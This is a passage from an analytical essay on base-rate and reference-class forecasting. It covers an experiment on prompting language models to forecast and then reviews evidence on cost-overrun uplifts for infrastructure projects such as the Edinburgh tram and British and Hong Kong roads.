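Language models allow a cleaner design. A researcher can put the same question to the same model with and without one extra instruction, and neither later news nor the model's previous answer can affect its response. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 such instructions with a plain request for a probability. It tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on 100 yes-or-no questions that closed in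 December 2024. The models gave no forecast about 3% of the time.

One instruction, "Base Rate First", is almost exactly the advice that human forecasters receive. It told the model to consider how often similar events had happened before looking at the details, and then to adjust from that starting point. Here is how it compared with some of the others, with the printed figures doubled to match the 0-to-2 Brier scale (a minus sign means better forecasts):

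| Added instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.028 |
| Start from the base rate, then adjust | −0.022 |
| Reason step by step | −0.022 |
| Combine several reference classes | −0.008 |
| Consider how a similar past event unfolded | −0.004 |
| Start from a prior and update it by Bayes' rule | +0.060 |

Of these, only the harm from the Bayesian instruction is statistically secure. The p-value for "Base Rate First" is about .04 before correcting for the number of instructions tested and .25 after. (The paper reports .774, apparently because the correction was applied twice.) A simpler analysis found a gain of 0.032 that remained significant after correction (p = .036), but it treated the answers as independent even though all four models answered the same 100 questions.

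An improvement of 0.022 would be useful, since it is about half of what people gained from the whole course in Year 1. But the instruction to "reason step by step" did equally well without mentioning base rates, so perhaps the models benefited from any prompt to think before answering. In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the two instructions and found no improvement over the plain request. That experiment added o1 and o1-mini, OpenAI models that reason at length before they answer, and none of its 18 prompts reliably helped.

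The Bayesian result suggests that forecasters can start from a sensible estimate and still go wrong when they adjust it. The Bayesian instruction also asked the models to start with a prior based on historical data or general knowledge, but it then asked for a new estimate after each piece of information. The models' answers were an average of 20 percentage points from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain request. They may have treated weak or overlapping facts as if each were fresh evidence.

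In some respects, these tests made it hard for base rates to improve accuracy. The models' training data ended between 5 and 14 months before the questions closed, and the prompts supplied no recent news, so the models had few details to distract them. Base rates were also nearly useless for some questions, such as whether a French airport would be warmer on December 15 than it had been a week earlier, where past temperatures suggest a probability near 50%. They were very informative for others, such as whether a vaccine against a particular bacterial infection would exist within a week.

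All six models date from 2024, so the exact figures probably won't hold for current ones. Newer models that search for information and reason before answering may look for base rates unprompted, in which case telling them to do so would add even less. But they might also use the instruction better, because they can look up past cases instead of guessing the rate.

### Using a base rate and starting with one

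None of these experiments separates the effect of using a base rate from the effect of starting with it. The argument for starting with it rests on anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to one's first number. Researchers could test the effect of order by giving everyone the same base rate and case details and varying only which comes first. If anchoring matters as much as the advice assumes, people who see the base rate first should end up closer to it. Whether their forecasts are also more accurate would depend on how informative the details are.

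The instruction about 100 similar cases is the closest to such a comparison. Models given it had to estimate a frequency but were not told to set the details aside, and they did at least as well as with "Base Rate First". But they still had to estimate the frequency before giving a final probability, so the order was much the same. Another of the 37 instructions was not to be influenced by initial values, and it made no difference to accuracy. Language models may not anchor as people do, so neither result is much evidence about human forecasters.

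Planners of large projects usually prepare a detailed estimate first and then correct it using the record of similar projects, so any success they have is evidence for using base rates but not for starting with them.

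## Reference-class forecasting in large projects

Base rates suit construction forecasts better than political ones because every finished project has an estimate and a final cost, so planners can measure past errors directly. Flyvbjerg describes the method in three steps: planners choose a class of similar finished projects, work out the distribution of their cost overruns, and use it to correct the estimate for the new project.

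Suppose engineers estimate that a tram line will cost £100 million, and ten comparable lines overran their estimates by 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 80, 100 and 150%. The median overrun is 45%, so an uplift of 45% would have covered half of the past lines, and it gives a budget of £145 million. If the city will accept only a 20% risk of overrun, it needs an uplift of 80%, which would have covered eight of the ten lines and gives a budget of £180 million.

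The budget of 180 is cautious, but it is not the most accurate forecast. If the new line is equally likely to repeat any of the ten results, the original estimate will miss the final cost by 54 on average, the budget of 145 by 34, and the budget of 180 by 44. In a study that only counts how many projects stayed within budget, however, 180 will score higher than 145, and a budget of 1,000 would score higher than either.

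Britain's Department for Transport published standard uplifts in 2004. Flyvbjerg gives them alongside the record of overruns in constant prices:

| Type of project | Average overrun | Standard deviation | Uplift for a 50% risk | Uplift for a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 44.7% | 38.4 | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% | 62.4 | 23% | 55% |
| Roads | 20.4% | 29.9 | 15% | 32% |

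Planners apply the same percentage adjustment to every project of a given type unless they have good evidence that a project differs from the rest. The method can therefore remove an average bias, but it doesn't help predict which of two railways is more likely to go wrong. How much it helps depends on how large the bias is compared with the spread. Removing the average overrun would cut the typical (root-mean-square) error from about 59% to 38% for rail, but only from 36% to 30% for roads. These are best cases because the correction is tested on the same projects used to calculate it.

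### The Edinburgh tram

The first recorded use of reference-class forecasting was in October 2004, when the engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the plans for Edinburgh's Tram Line 2 for a committee of the Scottish Parliament. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million for risk and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Arup instead applied the rail uplifts to the base cost, which gave £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. Arup thought that even these figures were probably low, because the uplifts were for projects with a full business case and Line 2 did not yet have one.

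Edinburgh's reference-class forecast can't be checked against an outcome, because the city went on to build a different tram scheme. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, write that the 2007 business case put the cost of a line from the airport to Newhaven at £498 million. It dropped the uplift for optimism and relied on a 15% risk allowance, which its planners believed gave them 90% certainty. The government's rail data implied that 90% certainty required a 68% uplift. The tram's cost overran by 52% in real terms, and the line that opened in 2014 stopped short of Newhaven.

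Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, two critics of the method, have cited the tram as one of its failures. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues reply in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018) that the planners had abandoned the method, and that a budget set at 80% certainty should be exceeded one time in five anyway. Both points are fair, but the second also means that one project staying within budget is hardly evidence for the method.

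### Tests on finished projects

Most tests apply the method retrospectively to completed projects. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 papers, including several such tests. In one, Bayram and Al-Jibouri used records of 420 public buildings in Turkey and found that uplifts made the cost estimates more accurate. The method did best before the design stage. Once detailed estimates were available, simple regression and a type of neural network did better, presumably because there was more useful information about each building by then.

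Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) tried four reference classes on a construction project, ranging from construction in general to office finishing work. According to Cantarelli and colleagues, reference-class forecasting was more accurate, timely and stable than two other methods, but only when the past projects closely resembled the new one. The other methods were Monte Carlo simulation, which combines planners' estimates of separate risks in many random trials, and earned value management, which extrapolates from spending and progress so far. The stability result means little, since reference-class forecasting makes one forecast at the start and never changes it.

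In *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's major roadworks projects*, Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok (2016) took 18 finished projects, left each out in turn, and calculated uplifts from the other 17. The median uplift would have covered the cost of nine of the 18, which they took as confirmation that it carried a 50% risk. But the test is less favorable than it looks, because with an even number of projects the median must cover exactly half of them, barring ties. If the project left out is from the half with smaller overruns, the median of the rest will be above its overrun, and otherwise it will be below.

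The results that Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok list for each project show that the uncorrected estimates missed the final costs by an average of 34% of the estimate. The average error was still 34% with the median uplift and rose to 41% with the uplift for a 20% risk of overrun. The projects overran by 11% on average, but individual results ranged from 52% under the estimate to 68% over. The correction made overruns less common but did not bring the estimates closer to the final costs on average.

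### What happened after adoption

*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) is the most ambitious study of the method in real use. It covers 107 transport projects costing over $100 million each, all approved after 2003 and completed before 2019. The 39 British projects used reference-class forecasting and the 68 American ones used Monte Carlo simulation. Park reports that average overruns in Britain fell from 38% before the method was introduced to 5% afterwards.

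The two British figures come from very different samples. The government had not kept records of earlier projects, so Park took the 38% from a 2002 review of 50 large public projects by the consultancy Mott MacDonald for the Treasury. That review covered public procurement in general, whereas 35 of Park's 39 British projects were roads, which tend to overrun less. A fairer starting point might be the 20% average for roads in Flyvbjerg's records.

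Park also measures overruns against budgets that include contingency, so the uplift lowers the measured overrun even if nothing else changes. The average road in Flyvbjerg's records cost 120.4 for every 100 estimated. If the planners had added the standard 15%, the same cost would have exceeded the budget of 115 by 4.7%, which is also Park's average for British roads. The match is this close partly by luck, since Flyvbjerg's roads come from many countries, but it shows that the uplift alone could account for the improvement.

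That still benefits a treasury that funds many roads, which needs its budgets to be about right on average, as these were. However, individual results ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over, with a standard deviation of 40 points, compared with 27 in the United States. The median British project came in 5% under budget. A British transport official had told Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok in 2012 that the uplifts were proving too high. These figures show no sign that planners had become better at telling cheap projects from expensive ones.

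The American comparison is meant to rule out that estimates were improving everywhere. Average overruns were similar, at 5.3% in Britain and 7.7% in the United States. But British budgets are set to have a 50% chance of being enough and American ones a 70% chance, so Park raised the British budgets on paper to the 70% level. The adjusted British average was an underrun of 4.7%, which Park reports as significantly different from the American figure (p = .032). That p-value matches a one-sided test; the usual two-sided test gives about .065.

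Park's better evidence is that 62% of British projects finished within budget, against a target of 50%, while only 53% of American projects did, against a target of 70%. The British rate was closer to its target. However, the two countries differ in many other ways, and the study leaves out canceled projects and any cost growth before the design was complete.

Australian results show that a correction based on past projects can be too large. Liu, Wehbe and Sisovic (2010), in *The accuracy of hybrid estimating approaches*, studied a state road authority that used its past projects to set contingency ranges. Its 36 projects cost an average of 9.7% less than estimated. In a survey of 38 other Australian projects, which probably used conventional fixed contingencies, final costs averaged 3.9% more than estimated, with somewhat less spread. Liu and colleagues call the authority's approach more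 accurate because it led to fewer overruns, but its estimates were further from the final costs on average. They also recognize that persistent underspending ties up money that could have paid for other projects.

Two other studies are less favorable to the method. Themsen (2019), in *The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation*, followed a Danish public project worth 23.6 billion kroner that failed to meet its objectives despite using reference-class forecasting. Themsen argues that a network of people, organizations and tools shapes an estimate, so a statistical correction applied within that network doesn't escape its biases. Like the Edinburgh case, this single failure is weak evidence about the method's average accuracy. Themsen's explanation is still plausible, because somebody has to choose the reference class and the starting estimate.

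Fridgeirsson (2016) examined 110 transport projects in Iceland and, according to Cantarelli and colleagues, saw no urgent need for the road administration to adopt reference-class forecasting, because its estimates were already fairly accurate. This fits the arithmetic above, since a standard uplift has little to correct when estimates have little average bias, and could make them worse.

Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan (2022), whose study is also in the review, examined how corrected estimates would have changed investment decisions on 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. They found that the method would have stopped some dams that lost money but also some that were worth building, and would not have improved the portfolio's overall economic performance. A uniform uplift raises the estimated cost of every dam, so it eliminates those with the thinnest expected margins,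 which are not always the ones that turn out badly.

Cantarelli and colleagues find substantial evidence that the method makes cost estimates more accurate, but say the results are inconsistent and often come from few projects. The studies differ so much in design that combining them would be difficult. Cantarelli's team has links to both sides of the debate, which makes its conclusion somewhat more credible. Cantarelli has written with Flyvbjerg, and co-author Jeffrey Pinto has written with Love and Lavagnon Ika, another prominent critic.

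### The dispute over causes

Flyvbjerg attributes overruns mainly to two kinds of bias. Optimism bias is an honest tendency to expect things to go better than experience warrants. Strategic misrepresentation occurs when promoters deliberately understate costs or exaggerate benefits to get a project approved. Love, Ika and their colleagues put more emphasis on error, complexity and changes in scope. They also argue that large teams may cancel out some of their members' biases, and that estimators are sometimes too pessimistic.

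Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that honest errors should produce overruns and underruns about equally often, whereas 86% of the transport projects in their data overran. In their view, scope changes are real but not the root cause, because planners know they happen and keep underestimating them. They also cite interviews by the planning scholar Martin Wachs, in which one planner said he had repeatedly lowered cost figures and raised passenger numbers to satisfy a local politician competing for a federal grant.

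The interviews are good evidence that some planners lie. The 86% overrun rate shows that estimates are systematically low, but not why. Costs have more room to rise than to fall, so even an unbiased planner who reports the *most likely* cost will see more overruns than underruns. Only a very lopsided distribution would produce a rate of 86% this way, so bias of some kind probably contributes, but the rate can't distinguish optimism from lying.

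Much of this dispute makes no difference to accuracy, because an uplift will correct the next estimate if it is too low by about as much as the previous ones were, whether the planners were naive, dishonest or unlucky. The disagreement over how to measure overruns matters more. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui prefer to measure from the contract price, while Flyvbjerg and colleagues prefer the budget at the time of the decision to build, which usually produces larger overruns. Either baseline can be right, but planners will get the wrong answer if they take an uplift from one stage and apply it at another, as Arup feared in Edinburgh.

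Promoters who anticipate the correction can offset it. Someone who wants a road to appear to cost £100 million can submit an estimate of £87 million, which the 15% uplift will raise to about £100 million. Flyvbjerg wrote in 2006 that the method had little potential where misrepresentation was the main problem, unless governments also rewarded accurate forecasts and punished misleading ones. Kahneman was more hopeful, telling Park that it should also reduce deliberate bias, provided that independent agencies did the checking. Park takes the British results as support for Kahneman, but they don't show which of the original estimates were dishonest.

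The critics' explanation also matters if planners can recognize complexity or a vague scope in advance. They could then give riskier projects larger uplifts, which would improve on using a single percentage for all. Some research suggests that such adjustments could help. Cantarelli and colleagues report, for example, that in simulations by Bordley (2014), combining a reference class with a model of the particular project produced smaller errors than either did alone.

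But such adjustments can reintroduce optimism. In 2005 Edinburgh's planners cut their allowance for optimism from 44% to 24% because they believed they were managing the risks better. Flyvbjerg and Budzier point out that the planners could not know whether this was true until construction. The planners had also classified the tram as standard civil engineering, a category for which the Mott MacDonald review had data on just three projects, all roads.

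### Whether generous budgets get spent

If a project has more money than it needs, its managers and contractors may find ways to spend it. Flyvbjerg accepts this objection and recommends tight contracts and strict cost control alongside the uplifts. Another safeguard is to withhold the reserve from project managers until a real need arises.

Such spending would also make the method look more accurate than it is. Suppose a road would have cost £110 million under a tight budget, but its managers have £115 million and spend it all. The forecast then looks perfect, but the public has paid an extra £5 million. British projects evidently didn't always use up their budgets, since the median one cost 5% less than budgeted. But nobody knows what they would have cost with smaller budgets, so Cantarelli and colleagues call for research that follows projects after the uplift.

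Some of the favorable evidence comes from people with a stake in the method. The Department for Transport appointed Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi to produce its uplifts, and Flyvbjerg later served as an expert witness for the Edinburgh inquiry. The Hong Kong government commissioned the study of its roads. The co-authors were the government's permanent secretary for public works and a director of a consulting firm.

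Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that a dozen independent evaluations support the method's accuracy, but they name only nine works. One, by Chang and colleagues, is about political forecasting in the Good Judgment Project, and another is Liu and colleagues' study of the Australian roads that came in well under their estimates. Independent researchers would also have trouble rechecking the overruns behind the uplifts, because the organizations that supply such data often insist on confidentiality, according to Flyvbjerg and colleagues.
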